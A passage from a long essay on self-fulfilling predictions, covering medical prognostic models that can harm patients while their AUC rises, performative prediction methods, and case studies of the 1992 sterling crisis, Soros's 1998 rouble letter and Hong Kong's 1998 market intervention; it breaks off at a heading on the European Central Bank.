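Hospitals have a clear goal and control much of what happens after a prediction. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients a model predicts will live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients who would benefit most.

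In a hypothetical example of how the harm can look like success, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without. Overall survival is 50% when everyone receives radiotherapy and falls to 40% once the centre follows the model.

Researchers often judge a medical model by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the patients with bad predictions are dying more often.

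Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a treatment never does harm and doctors reserve it for patients with good predictions, the AUC can't fall, whether or not the model was any good. Whether patients benefit depends on what doctors did before. A rise in the AUC means that the model did harm if doctors had treated everyone, and that it helped if they had treated no one.

When doctors reserve a treatment for patients with bad predictions, a fall in accuracy can be the aim. Cholesterol drugs prevent some of the heart attacks that a model predicts, so if nobody received them before, a lower AUC is a sign that they are working. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case from American school districts, which predict which students may not graduate in order to help them. If a district succeeds, many of its predictions will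 turn out to be false.

Checking calibration would reveal the harm in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues report that researchers check calibration much less often than AUC. They also proved that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for decisions. If 40% of a group survived before doctors used the model and 40% still do, acting on its predictions has not changed the group's survival rate.

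These proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. They show that harmful self-fulfilling models are possible, but not how common they are. Doctors do use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer, partly to avoid aggressive treatment that they expect to be futile.

Such predictions also make it harder to learn. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model used to deny a form of artificial lung support to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. If the technology improved enough to save them, nobody would notice, because none of them would receive it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a prediction can block learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. If doctors stop treating a patient who would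 have died anyway, they can't find out that treatment would not have saved him.

### What it takes to find the optimum

A forecaster can check whether her model is stable using only the data it has produced, but she can't know whether it is optimal without knowing how people would respond to models she has never used. Kehrenberg and colleagues therefore sort problems by how much the forecaster knows about the distribution map. If she knows it well enough to simulate it, she can test other models without deploying them. Otherwise she has to estimate it, which will introduce errors.

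Miller and colleagues propose doing this by first modeling the response, then choosing the best forecast as if that model were true. For the coin, two forecasts are enough to model the response if the forecaster knows it is a straight line. She publishes 60% and sees 62.5% heads, then publishes 70% and sees 65%, which implies an ε of 0.25. But the flips are random, so she would need about 18,500 under each forecast to measure ε with a typical error of 0.05.

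Errors in her estimates can easily raise her loss by more than steering lowers it. If she thought that ε was 0.35, she would publish 83.3%, and her loss would be 0.239, higher than at the stable point. Even if she knows μ exactly, she does better than simple retraining only if her estimate of ε falls between about 0.13 and 0.31. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) proves more generally that if a forecaster knows the response only to within a certain range, some of the extra loss remains however much data she collects from before the model's release.

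She could instead learn by trial, adjusting the model slightly and seeing how the loss changes. Under the best guarantee in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026), the number of samples she needs grows with n²/δ⁵, where n is the number of parameters and δ the error she will tolerate. Halving δ multiplies the samples by 32. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) finds a trade-off between changing data and learning from it, in which more aggressive interventions improve outcomes but make the model generalise less well.

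New model releases may be scarcer than data. Farina and Perdomo point out that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method finds a stable mixture, a set of models from which the owner picks at random, with close to the fewest possible releases. It works however people respond, as long as the loss is bowl-shaped. Halving the tolerated error adds a fixed number of releases under their method, but multiplies the number of releases under the approach in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026).

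No comparable method exists for the optimum. Farina and Perdomo say that the available approaches are relatively scarce and that all of them make significant simplifying assumptions about the response. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that when people deliberately change their features to get a better prediction, even finding a model that no small change would improve can be computationally hard.

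A platform can at least keep experimenting, whereas a finance minister who announces that a currency will hold can't announce the opposite to the same traders the next day and compare the results.

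## Whether Soros broke the pound or foresaw its fall

On 16 September 1992, the Bank of England sold $22 billion of its reserves in a few hours to hold the pound's exchange rate with the German mark. It failed, and that evening Britain left the Exchange Rate Mechanism. In October the Daily Mail printed a picture of George Soros under the headline "I Made a Billion as the Pound Crashed", and he became known as the man who broke the Bank of England.

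Soros's profit doesn't show whether he broke the pound, because a trader who causes a collapse makes the same money as one who only foresees it. We also can't observe how that week would have gone without him. There is good evidence about timing, though, because the Bank of England has made its currency dealers' daily reports public.

### Why the peg was under strain

Britain had joined the ERM in 1990, mainly to bring down inflation. The rules let the pound trade within 6% of its central rate. At the floor, 2.7780 marks, the Bank of England had to buy every pound anyone offered it during London trading hours.

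By 1992 the peg required higher interest rates than suited the British economy. Germany was spending heavily on its formerly communist east, and its central bank, the Bundesbank, feared inflation. *Imported or Home Grown?* (Eichengreen and Naef, 2020) records that the Bundesbank raised its discount rate from 6% at the end of 1989 to 8.75% in July 1992. Other members had to keep their rates high too, or money would leave for Germany. Britain was in recession, and its mortgage rates generally weren't fixed, so any rise immediately hurt homeowners, who were the Conservative government's core voters. It was the kind of peg Obstfeld had in mind, one that a government can defend but may decide isn't worth defending.

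Some of the pressure came from outside Europe. Investors who left a weakening dollar mostly bought marks, which then rose against the pound and the other ERM currencies. Eichengreen and Naef found that this explains a significant part of the pressure, and British policymakers could have done little about it.

Politics added to the pressure. In June, Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which set out the path to a single European currency, and France was due to vote on it on 20 September. If the plan failed, governments would have less reason to put up with German interest rates. Traders sold other currencies before the pound. Finland dropped its peg on 8 September, and Italy devalued the lira by 7% the following weekend.

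### A bet with almost no downside

Soros's Quantum Fund held about $7 billion that August, and Stanley Druckenmiller managed it day to day. In a talk at the Lost Tree Club, Druckenmiller (2015) recalled that his British housing analyst had warned him of a recession. Germany was raising rates and Britain needed to cut them, so he thought the link between the two currencies couldn't last and bet $1.5 billion against the pound.

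On 8 September, Soros was in the audience in Basel when Helmut Schlesinger, the president of the Bundesbank, said he could give no guarantees about interest rates. According to Mallaby's *More Money Than God* (2010), a history of hedge funds, Soros asked him afterwards what he thought of the ecu, the forerunner of the euro. Schlesinger said he liked the idea of a European currency but would have preferred to call it the mark. Soros took this to mean that the Bundesbank would not soften its policy to rescue its neighbours, and rang Druckenmiller to say the Italian lira was about to fall.

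Back in New York, the two men asked Robert Johnson, a currency specialist who was joining the firm, about the pound. In Mallaby's account, Johnson said that they would make 15% to 20% if the pound left its band and lose about half a percent if it didn't, and he put the chance of it leaving within three months at 90%. With a gain of 15%, they would break even on average if that chance were only about 3%. In *On Working with George Soros, and Breaking the British Pound*, Johnson remembers a possible gain of 18% to 20% and a possible loss of 1.25%, which puts the break-even chance at about 6%.

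On 3 September, Norman Lamont, the British finance minister, announced that he was borrowing about $14 billion to defend the pound. The pound rose because traders thought this would be enough. Soros and his colleagues at Quantum talked of selling $15 billion worth of pounds. Soros later told The Times, in remarks quoted in World Finance's *A spotlight on the man who broke the Bank of England*, that the announcement had amused them because Quantum alone wanted to sell about that much.

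### From Tuesday evening to Wednesday night

The Bank's dealers saw little of this coming. Naef, in *Britain's Last Currency Crisis*, quotes their reports of "no real pressure on sterling" on 9 September and "good two way demand all day" on the 10th. By Monday 14 September they had noticed that traders saw the pound as the next candidate for devaluation. On Tuesday it fell by 1.16%, and the Bank spent $788 million supporting it, a small sum compared with what it spent later. The prime minister's office told the press that the probability of a realignment was "zero".

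After the London market closed on Tuesday, word spread of an interview Schlesinger had given to Germany's *Handelsblatt* and *The Wall Street Journal*. He thought devaluing several currencies would have worked better than devaluing the lira alone, and he wouldn't rule out further pressure. *Handelsblatt* sent a summary to the news agencies before he had approved his quotations, and by 8 pm traders could read it. The Bank of England asked the Bundesbank about the story and learned only that it was "unauthorised". Mallaby reports that Lamont wanted an immediate denial, but Schlesinger planned to check the article at his office in the morning.

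At 4 p.m. that day in New York, 9 p.m. in London, Druckenmiller told Soros that he would sell another $5.5 billion worth of pounds, which would make the bet as large as the whole fund. By Druckenmiller's account, Soros winced and called the plan ridiculous, because such a good bet deserved twice the fund's value. In Mallaby's version, Soros told him to "go for the jugular". The two men phoned banks themselves to find buyers. The banks alerted their own traders to the huge orders, and those traders began selling too. Before London reopened, the pound had fallen below its floor.

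It was back on the floor when the market opened on Wednesday, since everyone knew that the Bank had to buy there. Naef reconstructs the day from the dealers' reports and from a note that the official in charge of the operation wrote four days later:

- Between 8:00 and 8:30 am, the Bank openly bought £325 million, and soon afterwards another £300 million. By 9:00 it had spent more than £1 billion, about 8% of the day's total.
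- At 11:00, the government raised interest rates from 10% to 12%. It normally announced such changes at 9:45, but John Major, the prime minister, had at first refused.
- At 2:15 pm, it announced a further rise to 15% for the next day. Sales slowed, but the pound stayed on its floor.
- At 4:00, Britain told the other central banks that it was leaving the ERM. Lamont told the public at 7:30, and the government cancelled the second rise.

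According to Mallaby, Druckenmiller and Soros took the two rate rises as a sign that the government was desperate, so they sold more pounds. The Bank was in the kind of policy trap that Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan described, in which a defence works only if traders see it as a sign of strength.

Eichengreen and Naef use a daily index to measure the pressure traders put on each currency. It combines the currency's fall, the gap between the country's interest rate and Germany's, and the amount the central bank spent supporting the currency. They measure each part in standard deviations from its 1986 to 1995 average, so that stable and volatile currencies can be compared.

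| September 1992 | Britain | Italy | Portugal | Spain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 11 | 0.9 | 13.2 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Monday 14 | 1.5 | −2.1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Tuesday 15 | 2.5 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 0.6 |
| Wednesday 16 | 49.7 | 30.6 | 22.9 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| Thursday 17 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 8.5 | 1.1 | 10.1 |

The British figure for Wednesday is the highest for any of twelve European currencies over about 3,200 trading days. On Tuesday, someone looking at the index would have worried about Spain, Portugal and Italy, and Britain's reading was lower than it had been on 25 August. A currency under high pressure didn't always fall, since Portugal kept its exchange rate that week.

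The calm figures before Wednesday are weaker evidence than they seem. The Bank's buying made up the largest part of the 49.7, so the index shows an attack mainly once a central bank is fighting it. In models of multiple equilibria, a fragile peg looks as calm as a sound one until traders expect one another to sell.

### The pound without Schlesinger's remarks

Naef thinks the interview broke the peg. The pressure surged in the few hours after the news came out, and he found no written record of another event that might explain it. In a later article, *A small remark with big consequences* (Naef, 2022), he calls the crisis mostly "friendly fire" from a fellow central banker.

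Naef also estimated what would have happened if Schlesinger had said nothing. He used a vector autoregression, a statistical model that forecasts each variable from the recent values of all of them. The model covers 1992 and includes pressure on the pound, the franc, the lira, the escudo and the peseta, the gap between British and German interest rates, and the exchange rate between the dollar and the mark. Naef removed the figures for pressure on the pound after 15 September, kept all the other data, and used the model to estimate that pressure over the next twelve days. The estimated pressure was substantial but far below the actual level. He cautiously concludes that without the remarks, Britain would not have been forced out of the Exchange Rate Mechanism at that point.

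The figures Naef kept are a problem because the interview affected them too. Pressure on the franc, for instance, jumped after Britain left. Without the interview, the other currencies would probably have been under less pressure that week, and the model would then have forecast even less pressure on the pound. Correcting this error might well strengthen Naef's case.

A more serious weakness is that the model was trained on months in which nobody had mounted a full attack on the pound. A run is a sudden break from the past, so a model of this kind would have failed to predict it whatever the cause. The gap between the forecast and the real figures therefore shows that something extraordinary happened on 16 September, but Naef has to rely on the timing to show that Schlesinger caused it.

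Quantum's selling could also explain the timing, because its orders went out the same night. The Bank's archive has no trace of those orders, but the people who placed them remember doing so. They also say they sold because of what Schlesinger had said, so he probably started the attack either way. The timing doesn't show whether the other traders were reacting to him directly or to Quantum's selling.

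Eichengreen and Naef call the interview a "wake-up call" about how far central banks would help one another. The ERM's founding agreement made that help unlimited, but an exchange of letters from the 1970s allowed the Bundesbank to stop buying a currency if it thought the country wasn't correcting its own policies. The Bundesbank had just used this exemption against the lira. Schlesinger's hint that it might not save the pound either therefore gave traders new information about the peg's actual strength. In the models' terms, he may have both lowered θ, the share of traders' money needed to break the peg, and told traders what to expect from one another.

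### Whether Britain would have left anyway

Soros defended himself by saying, "If I didn't do it, someone else would have done" (quoted in Amoore's *Dealer's short way to a billion*, 1992). He blamed the British government and the Bundesbank. In *How the market overwhelmed the central banks*, Jaffe and Machan (1992) agreed that he and the other winners had "bet on the inevitable", because governments were defending exchange rates that made political sense but no longer made economic sense.

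People tend to see an event as inevitable once it has happened, especially if they made money from it, so opinions from before the crisis are better evidence. In IPPR's *1992 and all that*, a former Treasury official recalls doubting Britain's ERM policy in May 1992. He argued that Britain needed much lower interest rates than the ERM allowed because demand at home was weak, and that its large current account deficit, even in a deep recession, was a sign that the pound was overvalued. The Treasury's entire senior management disagreed and said that there was no alternative and that things would get better.

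The aftermath also suggests that the peg was doing harm. Interest rates fell, and London share prices rose by almost a fifth in two months. Druckenmiller thought people should call the day White Wednesday instead of Black Wednesday. But governments often keep harmful policies for years, so the improvement afterwards doesn't show that Britain was bound to abandon the peg in 1992.

Johnson's estimate that the pound had a 90% chance of breaking within three months leaves some room for luck. If it is right, the interview and the selling that followed mainly decided the date, which is the role Burnside, Eichenbaum and Rebelo gave to beliefs. But the date could have mattered a good deal. The British authorities were preparing a defence for Monday 21 September, the day after the French vote, and Naef thinks the pressure might have faded once France had approved the treaty. If the government had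 got through that week, it might have got through the autumn. Nobody can check this, but France's experience comes close to showing what might have happened.

### What France did differently

The attack moved to the franc the day after Britain left. Between 17 and 25 September the Bank of France spent $35 billion, more than one and a half times what Britain spent, including $10.9 billion on 22 September alone. The selling then stopped, and over the next 23 trading days the bank bought back almost exactly the same amount of reserves. It had sold marks for 71.7 billion francs to support the currency and bought them back for 70.6 billion, a profit of more than a billion francs by Naef's calculation.

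Traders attacked the British and French pegs on a huge scale, but only the British peg fell. The two countries differed in several ways, so it is hard to attribute the outcome to a single cause. French voters narrowly approved the treaty during the attack. The Bundesbank actively supported the franc and made no unhelpful remarks. The French government wanted the single currency, whereas Britain had joined the ERM to control inflation. French families, unlike British ones, didn't have floating-rate mortgages, so France could raise interest rates for a while with less harm to voters.

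Druckenmiller relied on the last of these differences when he bet that the franc would hold. Quantum bought large amounts of French bonds, which soared in 1993. Soros told Jean-Claude Trichet, a senior French official, that he would not attack the franc because he worried that his own trading would be destabilizing. Mallaby finds the claim to selflessness "a bit much", given that the fund was about to profit from the franc's survival.

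Quantum's bet that the franc would hold supports the view that the fund was good at telling weak pegs from strong ones. The episode also shows that traders could sell $35 billion of a currency in little more than a week while the most famous speculator of the crisis bet against them. But they had just seen the pound fall, which may have given them more confidence and more money to trade with.

France's escape didn't last. Traders attacked the franc again in July 1993 after French and German officials failed to agree on interest rates. The Bundesbank spent about 47 billion marks supporting the franc in two days, and over the following weekend the ERM's members widened their bands from 2.25% to 15%. Bad policy alone doesn't explain the crisis, since France's inflation was showing signs of dropping below Germany's. The strength of both the franc's peg and the pound's had depended on what another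 country's central bank was willing to do.

Money alone didn't determine whether a currency peg held. Between June 1992 and August 1993, Sweden spent $56.8 billion, or 40% of its financial system's liquid liabilities, defending its peg and still lost it. Britain's net spending was 2.3% by the same measure.

### Adding up Britain's loss

Estimates of what the crisis cost Britain differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. The Bank got pounds in return for the $22 billion, so that sum was not itself a loss. Mallaby gets his figure of $3.8 billion by applying the pound's later fall of about 14% to the $27 billion he says the Bank spent in the first half of September.

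The Treasury's best estimate of the cost of intervention, reported in Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM*, was £3.3 billion, or $4.9 billion. This is the difference between the reserves Britain had at later dates and those it would have had without intervening. HM Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005) measures this gap at February 1994. An earlier minute, HM Treasury's *The cost of intervention* (2005), covers August 1992 to April 1993 and gives a figure of $4.19 billion. The estimate depends on the date because the value of the marks and dollars Britain gave up kept changing.

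Central Banking's *Treasury papers reveal Black Wednesday losses* treats the £3.3 billion as an opportunity cost and lists another £800 million that the government lost from its reserves between April and September. The total of £4.1 billion may be the source of the £4 billion in The Independent's *Britain's exit from ERM on Black Wednesday cost £4bn*.

Soros's gain is also uncertain. Mallaby puts the profit on the pound at over $1 billion, about a quarter of the loss he calculates. Jaffe and Machan's figure of $1.5 billion covers everything his funds made from that September's upheaval, including bets on marks, shares and bonds. The New York Review of Books notes that Soros has never publicly confirmed an exact figure.

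### How much was Soros's doing

Soros told The Times that his total position was almost $10 billion by Wednesday, or 37% of the $27 billion that the Bank spent in the first half of the month. Jaffe and Machan put the position at about $7 billion, and The Herald reports that Britain sold almost $40 billion over August and September. Using both of those figures would lower the share to 18%. On any of these figures, other hedge funds, banks and companies did most of the selling. But Quantum was easily the largest single seller, and without it the Bank might have lasted longer on Wednesday.

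Soros most resembles the large trader in Corsetti and colleagues' models who is well informed but hidden. He had questioned Schlesinger in person a week before the crash. Johnson adds that a consultant with good contacts at the Bundesbank had told the firm that the bank would not cut rates again to help Britain. Hardly anyone outside finance knew who Soros was. "Then came the sterling crisis," he recalled in Strategic Study India's *The World According to George Soros* (2018), and "suddenly I became a celebrity". The public learned of his bet only on 24 October, so the crowd can't have sold pounds because he was known to be selling.

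The banks that took Druckenmiller's orders, however, could see that he was selling, and some of them copied him. Mallaby writes that his selling drove "legions of imitators". This is the best evidence that Quantum led others to sell in addition to selling pounds itself, but it comes largely from people close to the trade, who may overrate their influence. The banks had also read the same news that evening, so they had good reason to sell whatever Quantum did.

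Imitators did not help Soros, because once everyone was selling pounds, Quantum struggled to find buyers. It got only about two-thirds of the way to its $15 billion target. When another fund manager said on a call on Tuesday that he was still managing to sell pounds, Soros broke in and demanded to know where. If Soros had needed followers to break the peg, he would hardly have minded competing with them for buyers.

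The odds of the bet support the same conclusion. By Johnson's two sets of figures, the cost of attacking (t in the global game) is only about 0.03 or 0.06. Even at the higher cost, small traders alone would bring down any peg with a strength below 0.94. A hidden, well-informed trader with a fifth of the market's money would raise that limit only to about 0.95, so in the model a large trader adds very little when attacking is this cheap.

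It also leaves the puzzle of why the pound had held for weeks while traders had much the same cheap bet available. Either the peg was strong enough to survive until Tuesday evening, or traders didn't yet expect one another to sell. Schlesinger's interview could have changed both. It cast doubt on German support, and it was a coordination signal, a public statement that leads many people to expect the same action from one another. Soros called it a "clarion call for everyone to get out of sterling", and he built most of his position after hearing it.

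So Soros seems to have foreseen the pound's fall and sped it up rather than caused it, though we can't rule out that the peg would have survived with a little more time. Mallaby takes a similar view of another hedge fund manager, Paul Tudor Jones, who he thinks could trigger a market move but couldn't push a market against economic forces. He compares Jones to a boy on a mountain who can start an avalanche but can't make snow fall uphill.

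In September 1992, Schlesinger came closer than any other actor to making his own prediction come true. He suggested that more currencies should have devalued, and within a day the pound had been forced out of Europe's system of fixed exchange rates. Naef believes that the Bundesbank got the realignment it wanted by using the press against the pound. Others think that Schlesinger may not have known that the newspapers would quote him, and he has since written that he regrets the effect of a general remark that was "not focused especially on the pound". It is hard to see how he could have planned on that effect. A week earlier in Basel, he had publicly refused to promise anything on interest rates and had cast doubt on the fixed exchange rates, but the index of pressure on the pound was 0.9 that day and did not change the next.

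## What happened when powerful actors announced an outcome

Schlesinger seems to have set off the run on the pound without meaning to. After 1992, Soros could hardly comment on a currency without realizing that he might move its price, because traders knew his name and paid attention. On 13 August 1998, the Financial Times printed a letter from him about Russia, whose central bank was spending its reserves to keep the rouble close to a fixed rate against the dollar.

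### The letter about the rouble

In *The Only Way for Russia to End Its Crisis* (1998), Soros wrote that the meltdown of Russia's financial markets had reached "the terminal phase". Bankers and brokers had borrowed against their securities, their lenders wanted the money back, and the forced sales were swamping the market. He proposed devaluing the rouble by 15% to 25% and then setting up a currency board, under which a central bank may issue local money only if it holds foreign currency to match.

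Soros estimated that Russia needed $50 billion in reserves, with $23 billion to back the money supply and $27 billion to cover government debt that investors might not renew over the next year. Russia had $18 billion and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had promised $17 billion, so he asked the G7 group of rich countries for the other $15 billion. He warned that the alternatives were default or hyperinflation.

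The letter advised devaluing with outside help and forecast what would happen without that help. Soros complained in a 1999 Frontline interview, *george soros*, that people hadn't understood what a currency board was, "but they understood what devaluation was". Traders acted on just the advice to devalue, although the plan made sense only as a whole.

Russian shares fell by more than 10% that day, and the exchange suspended trading for 35 minutes. Paterson (1998), in *Russia rebuffs Soros on call for devaluation*, reported that dealers blamed the letter, though fresh trouble in Asia had already unsettled them. The Russian finance minister insisted that devaluation was avoidable, and on Friday President Boris Yeltsin promised there would be none. Late that night, the officials in charge of Russia's finances met to compare the central bank's reserves with the debts coming due. Meier (1999),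 in *the russian market*, writes that they discussed Soros's letter "at length".

On Monday 17 August, the government devalued, stopped paying its short-term rouble bonds and imposed a 90-day freeze on private foreign debts. Time's *The Price Of Failure* put the effective devaluation at about 34%, roughly the rise the government allowed in the price of a dollar, from 7.1 roubles to 9.5. A rise of that size would cut the rouble's value by about 25%, the top of Soros's range. In September the government gave up the 9.5 limit and let the currency float. Without the currency board or the G7's money, Russia suffered both the devaluation Soros had recommended and the default he had warned about.

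The rouble was already very weak. The IMF lent Russia $4.8 billion on 20 July, and nearly all of it was gone within a few weeks, according to *Russia*, a chapter of the IMF's official history. By Meier's count, the central bank had $12 billion left, including about $4 billion in gold. The government needed an estimated $3.3 billion for debt payments in August alone, and parliament had refused to raise taxes. The day before the letter appeared, the central bank tried to limit the dollars it would spend defending the rouble, and the currency sank, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Weighs Action Amid Russia Woes*.

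Stanley Fischer, the IMF's second-in-command, later blamed Soros for triggering the crisis, along with the Russian authorities and the G7's leaders. *The Crisis of Global Capitalism*, strategy+business's review of a book by Soros, called the letter arguably a classic illustration of reflexivity, because it triggered the crisis it was meant to avert. Soros replied that the market would have collapsed anyway.

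He is probably right that the rouble would have fallen anyway, and Fischer may be right about the timing. At the end of July, Fischer had written that he wanted to press the Russians into action "before we hit a brick wall in September". Anatoly Chubais, Russia's negotiator, told him around the same time that without better tax collection the government would have to devalue and default on part of its debt. If they judged the position correctly, the letter brought the crisis forward by a few weeks at most. It may also have influenced the officials who read it that Friday night, but they had the reserve figures too.

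### Losing $2 billion on a correct forecast

Traders and some IMF officials assumed that Soros was betting against the rouble, as he had bet against the pound. The Independent's *OK, but what's in it for George?* suggested that fame had given him a second chance to win a bet on a currency's fall, since if it failed to fall he could say in public that it should. He had admitted to something similar in 1993 when, as the Irish Times' *Wizard Soros casts spell over Moscow* recalls, he predicted in print that the German mark would fall and added that "for the sake of full disclosure, I am talking my book".

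In Russia, though, he had bet on recovery. He said in October 1997 that he had about $2 billion invested there, including a stake in Svyazinvest, the state telephone company. The Independent's *Outlook* noted that he had sold many of his rouble assets in the months before the letter, but could hardly gain from further turmoil. On 26 August, Druckenmiller admitted that the group had lost $2 billion in Russia, about 9% of the $22 billion he oversaw. Time reported that the loss turned a very good year into a mediocre one. Soros said the telephone investment was probably the worst miscalculation of his career.

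Soros would have struggled to make a bet large enough to cover that loss. If the rouble loses 25%, a short seller earns $1 for every $4 of roubles he sells. To make $2 billion from the devaluation he recommended, Soros would have needed to sell $8 billion worth, about as much as the central bank had left apart from its gold. He more plausibly stood to gain from the rescue, which would have brought $15 billion of other people's money into a market where he was heavily invested. That is also a reason to read his advice with some suspicion, though most traders suspected him of betting against the rouble.

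A month later, on 15 September, Soros told the US House Banking Committee that the global capitalist system was "coming apart at the seams". When a member asked which country was most vulnerable after Russia and Brazil, he declined to answer because such statements "can have a reflexive effect", according to the hearing record, *International Economic Turmoil* (1998).

Soros's funds had by then bet that American shares would keep falling, partly to make up for the Russian loss. Koenig reports in *Soros braced for more losses* that the Dow Jones index rose 13% from its low at the start of September, which left the funds exposed to further losses. Soros had expressed his gloom to Congress and the press, but he evidently couldn't hold down a market as large as America's.

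### The yuan and the pound in 2016

In January 2016, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Soros said that a hard landing for the Chinese economy was practically unavoidable and that he was betting against Asian currencies. He didn't publicly say whether the yuan was one of them, but Chinese officials and newspapers assumed it was. Premier Li Keqiang called the idea of betting against China's economy absurd. The overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran a commentary headed "Declaring war on China's currency? Ha ha". The South China Morning Post's *How Beijing and Hong Kong sent billionaire George Soros packing* reminded readers of an earlier battle over the Hong Kong dollar.

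China was a far harder target than Russia. It had about $3.3 trillion in reserves and could restrict the movement of money out of the country. Earlier that month, a shortage of yuan in Hong Kong had pushed the overnight rate for borrowing them there to 66% a year, which made it very expensive to hold a short position. But money was leaving China fast, and the reserves fell by roughly $100 billion in January alone.

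No hard landing came that year. Official figures put growth at 6.7%, and the yuan fell by about 5% against the dollar between late January and December. A trader who had borrowed and sold yuan before Soros spoke could have made a modest profit, unless the cost of borrowing used it up. It isn't publicly known whether Soros made one himself. His remark started a quarrel with Beijing, but it is hard to find any movement in the currency that the outflow of money doesn't explain just as well.

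Five months later he warned British voters that the pound would fall sharply if they chose to leave the European Union. They did, and it fell. Yet his fund had bet that the pound would rise, and it appears to have lost money on that bet, according to *How George Soros Lost Money In a Bad Brexit Bet* (Gandel, 2016). His spokesman said that other, more pessimistic investments made a profit. Soros presumably hoped that this warning, like the rouble letter, would persuade people to prevent what he described. The rouble warning also came true, and the bets he held on that subject also lost money.

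### Whether large traders lead the herd

People remember Soros's statements partly because markets moved after them, and nobody keeps a list of the times he spoke and markets didn't move. Studies of large traders as a group are a better guide than one man's record to whether size brings influence or profit.

Corsetti and colleagues summarise two official inquiries into the Asian crisis that reached different conclusions. In a 1998 study, the IMF doubted that hedge funds had played a prominent part and said they had moved later than most other investors. In 2000, a working group of the Financial Stability Forum, a body of regulators and central banks, couldn't agree on whether manipulative trading by large funds had been pivotal in 1997, but it stressed that large traders might play a role in such crises.

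The two inquiries conflict less than they seem to. The IMF's covered Asia only up to late 1997, while the Forum's also covered the turbulence of 1998, when Hong Kong accused funds of attacking several of its markets at once. A fund that followed other investors in one crisis could have led them in another. The Forum's group also had only circumstantial evidence of aggressive trading, which could support a suspicion that the funds wanted to move prices but didn't establish that prices would have held steady without them.

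Wei and Kim (1997) looked at trading positions instead. They found that large participants' positions "Granger-cause" exchange-rate volatility, meaning that past positions and past swings together forecast future swings better than past swings alone. There was no consistent evidence that the large participants' trades made money. Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini repeated the test in 2002 with a larger sample that included more crises and got the same result.

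Despite its name, a Granger causation test can't show that the large traders caused the swings, because the result would be the same if they had only anticipated a turbulent month and taken positions for it. But traders with that much foresight, or with the power to push a rate where they wanted it, should have made money fairly regularly, so the lack of consistent profits counts against both explanations. It fits better with large traders being able to disturb a market without controlling its direction. The finding is an average over many traders and currencies, though, so it doesn't rule out an occasional success like Quantum's bet against the pound.

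### Hong Kong buys its own shares

On 14 August 1998, the day after Soros's letter appeared, the Hong Kong government began buying shares on the local stock market. It wanted to defeat speculators who it believed had found a way to profit from attacking the Hong Kong dollar even if its peg to the US dollar survived.

Hong Kong had the kind of currency board that Soros wanted for Russia. When people sell Hong Kong dollars under such a system, the amount of local money shrinks and interest rates rise automatically, which normally makes an attack too expensive. In October 1997, overnight rates passed 300%, according to The Independent, and the attackers gave up. But high interest rates also push share prices down. In the "double play", speculators bet against shares first and then sold the currency. In the global game's terms, the defence still raised t, the cost of attacking the peg, but it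 also made money for the attackers on their bet against shares.

The bets on shares were mostly futures contracts, which paid HK$50 for each point the Hang Seng share index moved. More than 100,000 contracts were open at the end of August, so a fall of 1,000 points would have earned those betting on a decline at least HK$5 billion in total. According to *Asian Financial Crisis* (2019), an essay by the then head of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the speculators wanted to drive the index down to 4,000. The index was at about 6,600 when the government stepped in, and a fall from there to 4,000 would have earned them about HK$13 billion.

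The authorities didn't say in advance what they would do. Over ten trading days they spent HK$118 billion, about 18% of the fund that backed the currency, buying shares in the 33 companies in the index. China's premier, Zhu Rongji, also publicly offered his country's reserves. On 28 August, when the August futures expired, shares worth more than HK$79 billion changed hands, and the HKMA was almost the only buyer. The index closed at 7,830, up 18% in two weeks.

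The attackers had lost heavily but hadn't left, since they moved their futures positions into September. According to the HKMA itself, Russia's default drove them out. Many hedge funds had lent to Russia because they believed Western Europe would rescue it. When that didn't happen, the banks that had lent to the funds withdrew their credit, and the funds had to close positions worldwide. They had also bet heavily against the Japanese yen, which jumped more than 15% in a few days in early October as they bought it back. By the end of October they had mostly left Hong Kong, and in late November the index reached 10,852.

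Hong Kong's spending stopped the fall in August, but the speculators' losses elsewhere ended the attack. In September the authorities also changed the currency board's rules to make it harder to manipulate, so it is difficult to say how another attack would have gone.

Admirers of Hong Kong's free markets disliked the intervention. The HKMA's *Defending Hong Kong's Monetary Stability* (1998) records that Alan Greenspan, the head of the American central bank, told Congress he didn't think it wise. Standard & Poor's, a credit rating agency, lowered the territory's rating from A+ to A. Webb-site's *Our letter on the Government's market intervention* (1998) argued that hedge funds succeed because they judge the value of shares correctly, and asked why a government that had let a bubble inflate should now stop prices from falling.

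By September 2002, the government had raised HK$140.4 billion by selling most of its shares, had received another HK$24.6 billion in dividends and other income, and still held shares worth HK$51.3 billion. The total, HK$216.3 billion, was about HK$98 billion more than it had paid. The speculators' retreat and lower American interest rates also lifted prices in autumn 1998, so the rebound does not prove, as the HKMA believes it does, that the market had been fundamentally sound. If Russia had avoided its financial crisis that year, Hong Kong might have had to keep buying.

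### A promise the European Central Bank never had to keep

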